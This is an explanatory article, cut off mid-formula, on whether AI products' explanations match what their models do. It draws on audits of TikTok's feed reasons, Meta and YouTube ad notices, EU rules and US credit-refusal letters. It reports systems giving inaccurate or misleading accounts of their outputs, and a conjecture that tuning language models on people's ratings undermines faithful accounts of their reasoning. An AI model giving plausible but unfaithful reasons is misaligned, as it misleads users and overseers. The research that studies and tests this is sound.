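# Do the explanations AI products give their users match what the models do?

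## What an explanation of an AI output claims, and how it can be checked

Many AI products explain their outputs to users. A video feed labels a clip "because you liked similar videos", a lender lists its grounds for refusing credit, a chatbot displays some reasoning above its answer, and a search assistant attaches links to its sentences. These are all user-facing explanations, meaning anything a product shows its user as the reason for an output or as the way it was reached. Explainable AI, the research field that tries to account for what machine-learning models do, has produced a large literature on how to make such explanations and a smaller one on whether they are good. Judging them is difficult partly because "good" can mean several things.

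The label on the video is *faithful* if it correctly reports the factors that led the ranking system to pick that clip. It is *plausible* if the person reading it finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. It is *useful* if it helps the person decide something, such as whether to watch the clip or change a setting. A label can be unfaithful even if what it states about the user is true. She may have liked a dozen similar videos, as the label states, while the system picked this one because it was spreading quickly in her city.

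Language model researchers also call an output "faithful" when it sticks to the user's input, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that people confuse the two senses. A summary can follow a document closely even if the model's account of how it wrote the summary is wrong, and whether an explanation is faithful depends on that account.

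### Faithful, plausible and useful come apart

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows this with a fictional system that classifies texts and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users who see highlighted commas grow suspicious and reject the output, so they do better with the highlighting than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its decisions. The example also shows that an explanation can be useful without being plausible, since the highlights that warn users are the ones that look implausible.

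It is easier to produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful, and one experiment did so deliberately. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked 80 people to guess whether old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last, then showed them the predictions of a supposed AI. Half of the participants also saw an explanation with each prediction. There was no model. The researchers chose the predictions so that half would be wrong. For each explanation, they picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that it had weighed most heavily in the prediction, and asked it to write up the reasoning. Of the 23 participants who commented on how plausible the results were, most found them plausible and two did not. No participant remarked that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although a system working from artist, country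 and lyrics would have had no information about it.

A faithful explanation may be neither plausible nor useful. A complete printout of a model's arithmetic would be completely faithful, but no user could read it. A short, faithful explanation might look odd, such as "People who open the app at this hour on this kind of phone tend to watch clips like this to the end."

### How to check for faithfulness

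Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject measuring faithfulness by how well users perform, for the reason their punctuation example illustrates.

How a product makes an explanation gives a first clue to whether the explanation is accurate. A *post-hoc explanation* comes after the output, from the same model or from another method. One common design trains a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, then uses it to produce a similar one for each decision. The generator learns to write convincing explanations, but nothing in the training guarantees that they are linked to the decision. A post-hoc explanation can still be accurate, and text that comes before an answer, such as a language model's chain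 of thought, also needs testing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when designers call a model "inherently interpretable", that too is only a claim until someone has verified it.

The most direct check is a *counterfactual test*, in which someone changes one input and sees whether the output changes. For the feed, this would mean removing only the likes from the account's history and seeing whether the clip still appears. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the company's People + AI Guidebook for product designers, describes an everyday version. A user of a plant-identification app suspects the app gave too much weight to the colour of some leaves, so she evens out the lighting on the bush and checks whether the classification changes.

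If the clip disappears when the likes are removed, the likes mattered, though something else may have mattered more. The likes may have contributed even if the clip stays, since a user who also follows the clip's creator might have been shown it for either reason alone. How strict the test has to be depends on what the company means by "because". If it means only that the likes were one of the reasons, the tester just has to show that they had some influence. Showing that they were the main reason also requires varying the other inputs and comparing the effects. Live feeds are harder to test because the available videos and the user's own history change between visits. Researchers get around this with sock-puppet accounts, which are automated accounts whose whole history they know and which they can set up to differ in a single respect.

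Erasure tests apply the same idea to feature attributions, which are explanations that score each part of an input, such as the highlighted text above. The tester deletes the highest-scoring parts and expects the decision to change, or deletes the lowest-scoring parts and expects it to stay the same. This is fully reliable only if each part contributes independently of the others, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. Other tests rest on other assumptions. In one, two nearly identical inputs with the same output should get similar explanations. In another, a method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. That standard seems harsh, because two models might reach the same outputs through different processes.

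All of these tests are better at catching unfaithful explanations than at certifying faithful ones. A single counterexample is enough to show that a method is unfaithful, but proving it faithful would require checking a vast number of inputs, perhaps every possible one. Counterexamples will nearly always exist because an explanation simplifies the model and loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a strict yes-or-no standard is unproductive and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. For example, the feed's label might be dependable for accounts with years of likes but close to meaningless for new ones.

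Researchers have not yet settled how to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the model's decision process. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) found no agreed metric for language models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem". Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they use proxies, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. A test result is therefore evidence about one kind of influence, in one model, under the conditions of the test.

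### Calibrated trust

Usefulness should also be measured, by whether users have *calibrated trust* rather than by whether they trust the system more. Calibrated trust is higher when the system is right and lower when it is wrong. Ideally, according to Spillner and colleagues, people follow an AI's recommendation only when it is correct. Accepting a wrong output is called *overreliance*.

Trust and calibration can move in opposite directions. Suppose, for example, that an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and the user accepts or rejects each one.

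| Invented figures | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 56 (70%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 8 (40%) | 12 (60%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 30 points | 25 points |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 68 | 76 |

With explanations, the user accepts 80 answers, up from 64, and 12 of them are wrong, up from 8. She has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but a company that measured only trust would call the explanations a success.

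Her total of correct decisions, in the bottom row, still went up, because most of the answers are right and any push towards acceptance therefore raises the total on average. A user who accepted everything without looking would score 80, better than either column. Whether the explanations did harm depends on the stakes. They led her to accept 12 more right answers but also 4 more wrong ones, so they did more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is surely not the case for a film recommendation, but it might be for a drug dose.

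Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for counting how often they accept its answers. In the Eurovision experiment, 7 of the 40 participants who saw bogus explanations switched to the AI's choice at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none, yet the group with explanations reported slightly more trust. Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant differences, and only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire. The results are therefore weak evidence of the explanations' effect, but they are a reason to record behaviour as well as opinions.

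Such testing is rare. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the past decade and found that 126, or 0.7%, backed their claims of human explainability with evidence from people, according to *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*, a report in the Croatian technology publication Bug. The researchers had expected 30 to 40%.

### How much a product should explain

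Google PAIR bases its advice to designers on calibrated trust, which means that users know when to rely on an AI product and when to apply their own judgement. Designers should explain as much as that requires, which is usually not very much. PAIR advises that "the best explanation is likely a partial one" that describes a key element of the system or some of its data and leaves out whatever is unknown, highly complex or of no use to the user. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the label on the video, the plant app tells a user that she is getting a particular field guide "because you submit lots of pictures" of North American maples and oaks.

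There is a strong case that the most helpful explanation often doesn't describe the model's mechanism. The full mechanism of a modern model is unreadable, and the guidebook acknowledges that even the model's developers may not know precisely how it works. The hiker with the plant app still has to decide whether to touch the leaf. In another of the guidebook's examples, a running app warns that it is after 6pm and that its route recommendations don't include street-light data. The runner learns to rely on her own knowledge of the lighting, which a general warning to "be careful" would not have told her.

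There is also some evidence that more explanation can backfire. Researchers at Macquarie and Monash universities in Australia presented 1,107 delivery riders with a fine from an AI system and varied the explanation, according to Dong-Ilbo's *[DBR]AI 설명 많고 복잡하면 수용도 낮고 거부감 높아* (2026), a Korean press report. Acceptance rose when the explanation either cited details of the rider's late delivery or described how the rider could have avoided the fine. But riders who got both pushed back against the decision, which the researchers attributed to cognitive overload. This supports keeping explanations brief, but it doesn't show that brevity improves calibration, because the reported outcome is acceptance, and a platform would want riders to accept mistaken fines too.

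The guidebook recommends partial explanations for some products but not all. It says a phone camera that adjusts to the light needs no explanation, while software that a government uses in sentencing should come with one complete enough for a third party to replicate the results. Uxcel's *Balancing completeness with clarity*, a course page for designers, likewise says that one reason is enough for a social media feed but that a sentencing tool must explain everything.

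The opposing view is that an explanation presented as the reason must be the reason. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as a goal of the explainer. People explain to teach, find a fault or assign blame, but also to justify and persuade, and the paper concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. Developers tune language models on people's ratings of their answers, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* conjectures that this may work against faithful accounts of how the models reached those answers.

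These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a partial explanation can be perfectly faithful if the element it names really did matter. The problem arises when nobody knows which element mattered. Google PAIR acknowledges that identifying the influential data in a complex model is still an active area of research and only sometimes possible. A designer who has a convincing explanation but no way to test it may be tempted to use it anyway.

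The harm an unfaithful explanation does depends on how the user acts on it. It can still help someone who only has to accept or reject an output, as long as it tracks the system's accuracy. But a user who wants a different result needs to know what actually caused the current one. Someone who deletes her likes to clean up her feed wastes her time if they had nothing to do with the recommendation, and a rejected loan applicant who acts on the wrong reason loses much more. Companies can partly avoid this problem by changing the wording. "Because you liked similar videos" claims a cause, so a company that can't support that claim could instead write "Similar to videos you liked", which claims only a resemblance and is easy to check.

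Assessing an explanation therefore means asking what the company claims it shows, how the product generates it, what tests have found about whether it matches the factors that drove the output, and how it affects the number of right and wrong outputs that users accept.

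## Why TikTok and Facebook say you are seeing a video or an ad

TikTok lets users ask why a video appeared in their For You feed, the recommended videos on the app's home screen. Facebook and Instagram let users ask why they are seeing an ad. Both features have existed long enough for outside researchers to test them.

TikTok launched "Why this video" in December 2022. According to its launch post, *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022), users can open a video's share panel and tap a question mark to "see reasons why a particular video was recommended to you." The post listed four kinds of reason: the user's interactions (what they watch, like, share, comment on or search for), accounts they follow or TikTok suggests, recent posts from their region, and posts popular there. TikTok said the list simplified the technical details and promised more detail later, but still presented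 it as the reasons for a particular recommendation, not as a general description of the feed.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced "Why am I seeing this ad?" in 2014. One part of the notice, "Advertiser choices", lists the audience the advertiser asked for. In February 2023 Meta added a part called "Your activity". Pavón (2023), Meta's global director of ads privacy, wrote in *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* that this part would summarise how a user's activity on and off Meta's services "may inform the machine learning models" that shape and deliver ads. Meta extended the update to Instagram's main feed in October 2023, to Stories in May 2024 and to Reels in April 2025.

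Meta's "may inform" is a much weaker claim than TikTok's. A user who reads that liking a friend's post may have informed the models learns that Meta's systems can use the like, but not whether it affected the choice of this ad. Pavón said the update was meant to "help people feel more secure" and to increase Meta's accountability. A vague notice could make people feel more secure, but increasing accountability requires an accurate one.

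*Algorithmic Transparency in Personalized Advertising* (2023), by Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, three Meta staff who worked on the update, describes why it was difficult. The ad models use an extremely complex set of inputs and make "nonintuitive connections" between what people do and the ads they get. Several models feed into one another. The explanation also has to appear within one or two seconds, while the user is still looking at the ad. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Castleman and Korolova, describes the activity section as the output of models similar to the ones that inform ad delivery. If that is right, the explanation is accurate only as far as the output of those models matches that of the models used to deliver the ad.

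### How a feed picks a video

Feeds of this kind generally estimate how likely a user is to finish each candidate video, like it, share it and so on. They combine these estimates into a score, with the company deciding how much each one counts, and show the videos that score highest. Companies tune their feeds to maximise outcomes such as session length, engagement and return visits, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University.

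The reason for a recommendation is hard to give in one line, as an invented example shows. Suppose the system shows the clip with the highest score, and the score is the chance that the user finishes the clip plus five times the chance that she likes it. Clip A has a 50% chance of a finish and a 6% chance of a like, so it scores 0.80. Clip B has 60% and 3%, so it scores 0.75, and the user gets clip A. Without her history of liking similar clips, the system would have put her chance of liking A at 4%. A would have scored 0.70 and lost to B, so "because you liked similar videos" is a good explanation. But if B had scored only 0.65, A would have won even without her past likes. Whether the likes decided the outcome depends on which other clips were available at that moment, and no label includes that information.

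A real system has far more inputs, and an input may matter a lot for one video and hardly at all for the next. A short reason has to leave out nearly all of this, but some omissions are harder to justify than others. *Control your scroll*, a one-page TikTok guide from the New Zealand online-safety organisation Netsafe, lists "content enjoyed by others with shared interests" among the things the recommendation system learns from. The reasons in TikTok's launch post include nothing like that. TikTok would presumably have to give a different reason for a clip that reached a user because people with similar tastes enjoyed it.

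### Checking TikTok's reasons against what accounts did

In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (2024), Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou tested TikTok's explanations for its recommendations using automated sock-puppet accounts. They collected a large set of recommended videos and their explanations, then compared the explanations with the videos' metadata and the accounts' activity. For example, an account that had never posted a comment should never see a reason that refers to its comments.

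TikTok gave one account the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended, although the account had made no such comments. The researchers found that many explanations were incompatible with the accounts' behaviour in this way. The explanations also always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country".

The comment finding is unusually clear-cut. Most disputes about whether an explanation is faithful are about how much a factor mattered, but here TikTok cited comments that the user had never made. A charitable guess is that TikTok's software treats comments, likes, shares and viewing as one group of interactions and sometimes prints the wrong one. Even then, a user who wanted fewer such videos would conclude that she should stop commenting, which she wasn't doing.

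The comparison can only detect reasons that conflict with the record, so 34% is not the feature's error rate. For example, "You liked similar videos" passes for any account that has liked some, even if those likes had no influence.

The generic reasons are harder to judge. "This video is popular in your country" applies equally to everyone in the country, so it doesn't explain why one user got the video and her neighbour didn't. But it might still be accurate. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) studied TikTok feeds with bots and with data from real users. According to the summary in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), it found that only around 30–50% of the videos were personalised to the user's interests and interactions. Popularity may be the best explanation for many of the others. But a reason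 that TikTok attaches to everything doesn't help users tell which videos were personalised.

An explanation like "popular in your country" is least likely to satisfy people when the video is unfamiliar. For *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025) interviewed 30 people who use Facebook for at least two hours a day. They mostly wanted explanations for unfamiliar content, and wanted them to be short and non-technical and to come with some control. Most had not yet experienced such explanations, so the interviews record what people think they would like rather than what helps them.

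### Testing what drives the feed

It takes a counterfactual test to find out whether a reason is faithful or merely compatible with the record. Several groups have run such tests on TikTok, using pairs of accounts that differ in only one kind of behaviour, such as whether they like certain videos.

Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat these audits in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the earliest one. They ran pairs of bots through TikTok's website in four sessions of 250 videos, about a day apart. One bot in each pair was a control, and the other differed in its location, in how long it watched videos on chosen topics, or in whether it liked videos or followed accounts. Both bots in an additional pair behaved identically, which showed how much two feeds differ by chance.

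Getting this to work took nine person-months. An earlier audit had found that following accounts had the most influence, but in 2025 watching had the strongest effect, which grew when the bot watched a video for longer or more than once. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that TikTok had changed its algorithm. The bots' interaction data, which the researchers obtained from TikTok under European data protection law, suggested that the recommender may have ignored likes and follows in some of the tests. Following also seemed not to work on the website, even for accounts that weren't bots. Small changes to the set-up altered the results, and a different way of measuring personalisation could lead to completely different findings.

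Mosnar and colleagues borrowed some measures from Mousavi's audit, but they studied what drives recommendations, not whether the "Why this video" text was accurate. The 34% figure therefore describes how TikTok treated particular accounts at a particular time. It is good evidence that TikTok released a feature that could give plainly false reasons, but much weaker evidence of how often the feature does so today.

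Comparing pairs of accounts has another weakness. Two bots with the same instructions soon receive different videos, so their histories begin to differ in more than the one thing being studied. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) solved this in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* by cloning accounts. They worked out how TikTok's mobile app communicates with the company's servers, then replayed one account's viewing history on new accounts. The recommendation system treated these copies as indistinguishable, so the researchers could make them behave differently and attribute any later difference in their feeds to that behaviour.

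The experiment had three phases of 200 videos each:

1. An account searched for a topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting), watched 25 of the results, then scrolled through its feed, watching every video on the topic in full and skipping the rest.
2. The researchers made four copies. Two skipped all videos. The other two watched those on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested".
3. One copy of each kind carried on as before, while the other went back to watching the topic.

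They ran this five times for each topic, alongside accounts that had never shown an interest in it. Both signals reduced content on the topic, and "Not Interested" usually worked better than skipping. But when accounts went back to watching the topic, it soon dominated many of their feeds again. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with sports betting.

The study shows that a user's behaviour affects the feed, so TikTok is right to name it as a kind of reason. It doesn't show that the reason TikTok gives for any particular video is correct, because the researchers tested the app's controls and not its explanations. To test the explanations with the same method, researchers could give one copy a history of comments and another copy none, then check whether the videos TikTok attributes to comments appear only in the first copy's feed. The copies are not exact, since the researchers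 replayed the videos from the feed but not the 25 from the search. Bots also scroll more regularly than people do.

Opening an explanation may change which videos TikTok shows next. "Why this video" is in the share panel, and Kaplan and colleagues avoided opening that panel for every video because TikTok might treat it as a sign of interest. Mousavi's accounts had used the panel to collect video addresses. That could have affected which videos they received, but it can't account for explanations that cited comments the accounts never made.

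### The advertiser's choice and the platform's choice

Two parties decide who sees an ad. The advertiser chooses who is eligible to see it (*targeting*), and the platform chooses which of those people actually get it (*delivery*). Suppose a cookware shop targets adults in one city who are interested in cooking. The shop's budget covers 10,000 people, but 200,000 qualify. "The advertiser wanted to reach adults in your city" is true of all 200,000, so it explains why a user was eligible but not why Facebook picked her over the 190,000 who didn't get the ad.

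Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues drew this distinction in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), an early test of Facebook's ad explanations. They described three processes: the platform infers things about its users, the advertiser selects an audience, and the platform matches users with ads. The matching involves an auction, so the result also depends on what other advertisers bid and who is online. Facebook's explanations covered only the advertiser's selection, and the researchers tested whether those explanations were accurate.

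The researchers recruited people to install a browser extension that recorded ads and Facebook's explanations for them, and collected 26,173 ads from 35 users. They then bought ads aimed at the same people. Because they had chosen the targeting, they could compare it with Facebook's explanations, a comparison that sock-puppet accounts alone do not allow.

Facebook named at most one attribute, however many the researchers had used. Its choice depended on the type of attribute and how common it was, with preference for the most common. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive attribute by adding a harmless one that more people shared, which Facebook would show instead. Facebook also sometimes told users that the advertiser "may" have chosen an attribute that the researchers had never selected. So the explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading, even about the simpler half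 of the process.

Those results predate Meta's redesign of the notices, which now list several of the advertiser's choices. But advertisers have been making fewer choices. Facebook removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024, partly in response to civil rights settlements and new privacy rules. It also introduced Advantage+ Audiences, a tool that doesn't require advertisers to specify demographics or interests. Instead, Meta's models select people using past purchases, browsing and the behaviour of users who seem similar. As these decisions move from advertisers to the platform, notices that list the advertiser's choices contain less and less information.

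### Do the explanations help people change their ads?

Castleman and Korolova looked for the effects of this shift in early 2024. Meta presents its explanations as a way for users to work out which settings to change. One setting, "See less", lets users pick a topic they want fewer ads about. Facebook tells them "you won't get as many ads about that topic", but warns that some may still appear.

The researchers recruited 201 Facebook users in the United States and assigned 110 to parenting and 91 to body weight control. People had complained that ads on both topics were distressing. In three rounds about a week apart, participants shared a total of 3,868 ads from their feeds, along with Facebook's explanations. At the start of the second round, the researchers asked a random half of each group to mark "See less" for their topic. The table gives the average share of ads related to the topic,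 counting loosely related ads as half.

| Topic and group | First round | Third round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% | −2.4 points |
| Parenting, control | 13.0% | 19.1% | +6.1 points |
| Weight control, "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% | +7.6 points |
| Weight control, control | 2.9% | 16.1% | +13.2 points |

In both topics, the people who used "See less" did better than those who didn't, by 8.5 points for parenting and 5.6 for weight control, but neither difference was statistically significant, even at a lenient threshold of 10%. Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, which seems a little too strong. Each person shared only seven or eight ads per round, so a single ad could change that person's result by more than 12 points, and a study like this could easily miss a modest effect. The results do make it unlikely that "See less" gets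 rid of most of the unwanted ads.

The weight control figures probably rose in both groups because of the study's design. Most participants saw no ads on their topic at first, so the researchers asked them to visit the websites of advertisers such as WeightWatchers and Pampers, which use Meta's tracking code. This imitates someone who keeps reading about a subject while trying to avoid ads on it. The researchers argue that "See less" should work for such a person too, and Facebook's wording contained no exception for this case.

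The researchers also compared users within the group that had marked "See less". Parenting ads rose from 15.5% to 18.3% among women aged 25 to 45, whom the researchers considered most likely to be new parents, but fell from 18.7% to 4.1% among everyone else. This would be expected if Meta's models chose ads based on a user's similarity to other people and not on the interest she had asked them to disregard. But the result only just passed the lenient threshold after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and they found no such difference for weight control.

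The explanations did little to help users understand why they were seeing an ad. Castleman and Korolova examined ads that were plainly local, such as those with a town's name, a local phone number or a service like a health clinic. They expected the explanations to mention either a local area or something the user had done. For 67% of the local ads, the explanations gave only generic information, such as that the advertiser wanted to reach adults in the United States. They mentioned an interest for another 17% and an activity for 16%. Most explanations for ads that people had asked to see less of were also generic. Users can't change their age or country to get different ads, so they can't act on such explanations.

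Castleman and Korolova hypothesize that the explanation tool has not kept up with automated targeting. Meta built both the notices and "See less" around categories that advertisers pick. If a clinic now leaves the audience to Advantage+, Facebook can truthfully report that the clinic asked for adults in the United States, but the "Advertiser choices" section doesn't describe the model that picks out local people. The explanation would then describe the targeting accurately but omit nearly everything about delivery, which mostly determined who saw the ad.

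This is still a hypothesis. Meta does not publish how many advertisers use Advantage+ or mention it in the notices, so the researchers had to infer its use from the generic explanations, and they acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell. Facebook might also have left out local criteria that an advertiser did choose, as it left out attributes in 2018. Users would see the same explanation in either case. Researchers could distinguish the two possibilities by buying ads themselves, as Andreou and colleagues did, and comparing the explanations for local ads with and without Advantage+.

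Similarly, Burgess, Carah and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* that the explanations do not always match how the advertising system works, though they did not settle the cause. They combined their own walkthroughs of Facebook and Instagram with data from the Australian Ad Observatory.

Users who don't trust the notices may eventually be able to run their own tests. *Why am I seeing this* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates several fictional people, or personas, who differ mainly in one attribute, such as age, and browses websites as each of them. A user who suspects that she gets jewellery ads because she is a woman can compare the ads shown to a male and a female version of the same persona. Very different personas received different ads, and the 15 people who tried the tool used it to check their suspicions. They learned how advertising systems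 respond to a certain type of person, but not exactly why one of them got a particular ad.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has separate rules for feeds and ads. For feeds, Article 27 requires platforms to set out in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have for changing them. This is a general description of the system and not a reason for each video. For ads, Article 26 goes further. Users must be able to get "meaningful information", directly from each ad, about the main parameters that determined who would see it. (The right to have an individual decision explained, such as a refusal of credit, comes from other laws.)

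"Meaningful" can be interpreted in many ways. In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) use four criteria: an explanation should be detailed, make clear whether the advertiser or the platform made the choice, name the source of the data, and be accurate. They consider an explanation accurate if it includes every factor that contributed materially to showing the ad and excludes any that had no influence. This is close to a definition of faithfulness, but it is the researchers' interpretation, not the Act's wording.

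They applied the criteria to 48,511 explanations from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, which volunteers in Germany had collected with a browser extension. Facebook and Instagram did almost perfectly on detail, because about 99% of their explanations gave specific values, such as an age range or a country. On YouTube, 98.9% of explanations gave only a broad category, such as "Your activity".

Those high marks need some care, because a notice can be specific and true and still tell the reader almost nothing about why she in particular got the ad. The two groups of researchers judge much the same kind of sentence differently. Benzaamia and colleagues count "aged 18–24 and located in Germany" as precise because it states an age range and a place. Castleman and Korolova count "18 and older" in "the United States" as generic because it fits nearly everyone and points to no setting a user could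 change.

The platforms also differ in whom they hold responsible for showing an ad. Instagram attributes 56% of its reasons to the advertiser's choices and 33% to its own inferences from the user's activity. X attributes 88.6% to the advertiser and none to its own algorithms, even though it uses automated systems to decide who gets an ad, as the others do. YouTube usually doesn't say who made the choice.

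Most of this work classifies the wording of the explanations, which can't show whether they are true. For YouTube, the researchers also ran an experiment. They made the same 60 searches from four profiles: one not logged in, one with ad personalisation switched off, one with only search history switched off, and one with both switched on. All four profiles were shown 11 ads from the same campaigns. YouTube told the fully personalised profile that its search terms were a reason it saw the ads. For the other three, YouTube gave only the time of day and their general location as reasons.

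If the search terms brought up the ad for one profile, they very probably did so for the others, which had just run the same searches. So YouTube seems to have used the searches in all four cases but disclosed them in only one. The sample was only eleven ads, and an outsider can't completely rule out that the same ad reached different profiles by different routes. That is less likely because the researchers chose search terms that dependably trigger the same ads. Users who got the less detailed explanation had turned off some form of data use or had not logged in, and they may well care most about why they see an ad.

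The Act also requires very large platforms (more than 45 million users in the EU) to keep a public repository of their ads under Article 39, so that regulators, journalists and researchers can check what users can't. In their repositories, Meta, Google and X attribute every targeting parameter to the advertiser, even where experiments by Benzaamia and colleagues showed that the platform had introduced some of them. The repositories also don't match the notices. On Google, 46.5% of the targeting attributes shown to users were missing from the repository entry for the same ad, and on X 28.9% were. Benzaamia and colleagues regard this as compliance in form only, and they doubt that phrases like "based on your activity" meet the standard in Article 26.

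## The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit

An American lender that refuses someone credit must give the applicant its main reasons, or explain how to get them, and the reasons must be accurate. This duty is stricter than Meta's, since Meta can simply tell a user that liking a post "may inform" its ad models.

Suppose an applicant who earns $30,000 a year and owes $15,000 asks an online lender for $10,000. The lender's model scores her 30, and the lender approves only applicants who score 52 or more. Her rejection letter gives "income" and "amount of debt" as the reasons. The model produced only the score. Other software worked out the reasons afterwards and matched each one to a *reason code*, a short standard statement such as "income too low". The reasons are therefore a post-hoc explanation, and they can be wrong even if the lender believes them.

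### What the letter must contain

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also required lenders to explain refusals, and a federal rule called Regulation B sets out how. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. Cohen's *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so* lists the contents of the letter: the decision, the lender's name and address, a notice that the Act prohibits discrimination, the agency that oversees the lender, and either the reasons or the applicant's right to ask for them within 60 days.

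The lender must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. It can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so "you scored 30" isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, officially interprets the rule in its *Comment for 1002.9*. It says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

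Regulation B requires a lender to give its true reasons for refusing credit, but not to make them fully understandable. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It must also disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan.

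Congress required lenders to explain refusals mainly to discourage discrimination and to show where applicants fell short, so that applicants could improve their credit or correct a mistake in their records. A false reason defeats both aims. If the lender had refused the applicant because she was a woman, giving "income" as the reason would hide the discrimination and lead her to try to fix the wrong thing.

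### What the CFPB told lenders about complex models

Lenders have long scored applicants with simple points systems, but some have moved to machine learning models whose decisions they may be unable to explain. In a circular of May 2022, printed in the Federal Register (2022), the CFPB said that lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whatever technology they use. They may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand their own methods is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

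A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with how lenders word their reasons. Regulation B comes with a sample refusal form, reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that mirrors federal regulations. The form has boxes for reasons such as bankruptcy or insufficient collateral, and one marked "Other, specify". Under the circular, a lender could not just tick the closest box when the real reason wasn't on the list. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender thought her profession predicted her income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to name the type of shop, because "purchasing history" would be too vague.

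The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It said it might reissue some of the guidance later, according to the law firm WBK's bulletin, *Federal Regulatory Developments*.

The duty still applies, because the circulars only set out how the Bureau read the law and could not create obligations. Most of their content came from the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation, which remain in force. Under the commentary on the sample form, for instance, ticking the closest box was already not enough. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that a 2026 revision of Regulation B also left the notice requirements unchanged. That revision took effect on July 21, 2026. One of its three changes ended liability under the rule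 for lending policies that have a discriminatory effect without discriminating openly, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lawsuit against the revision was still pending in August, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026).

Lenders no longer have the explicit guidance on machine learning, including the footnote about checking approximations, but the basic advice to banks has not changed. *Compliance question of the month* (July 2026), in the bankers' association publication ABA Banking Journal, describes a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident. His income was sufficient, but the bank couldn't tell whether it would continue. The bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason. The journal advised against it because that was not the actual reason, and suggested wording about the continuation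 or stability of income.

States are adding their own rules. Colorado adopted regulations in November 2026 that require companies to make disclosures within 30 days of an adverse decision that an automated system materially influenced. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that lenders may use their federal notices for this if the notices also meet the state's requirements. Consumers may also ask to see and correct the data, and to have a person review the decision where that is commercially reasonable. The underlying law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement.

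### From a score to a main reason

To find out which factors cost the applicant the loan, the lender's software compares her with someone who would have got it, the *reference applicant*. It then divides the difference between their scores among the inputs, which is a form of feature attribution. The best-known attribution method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members:

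φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

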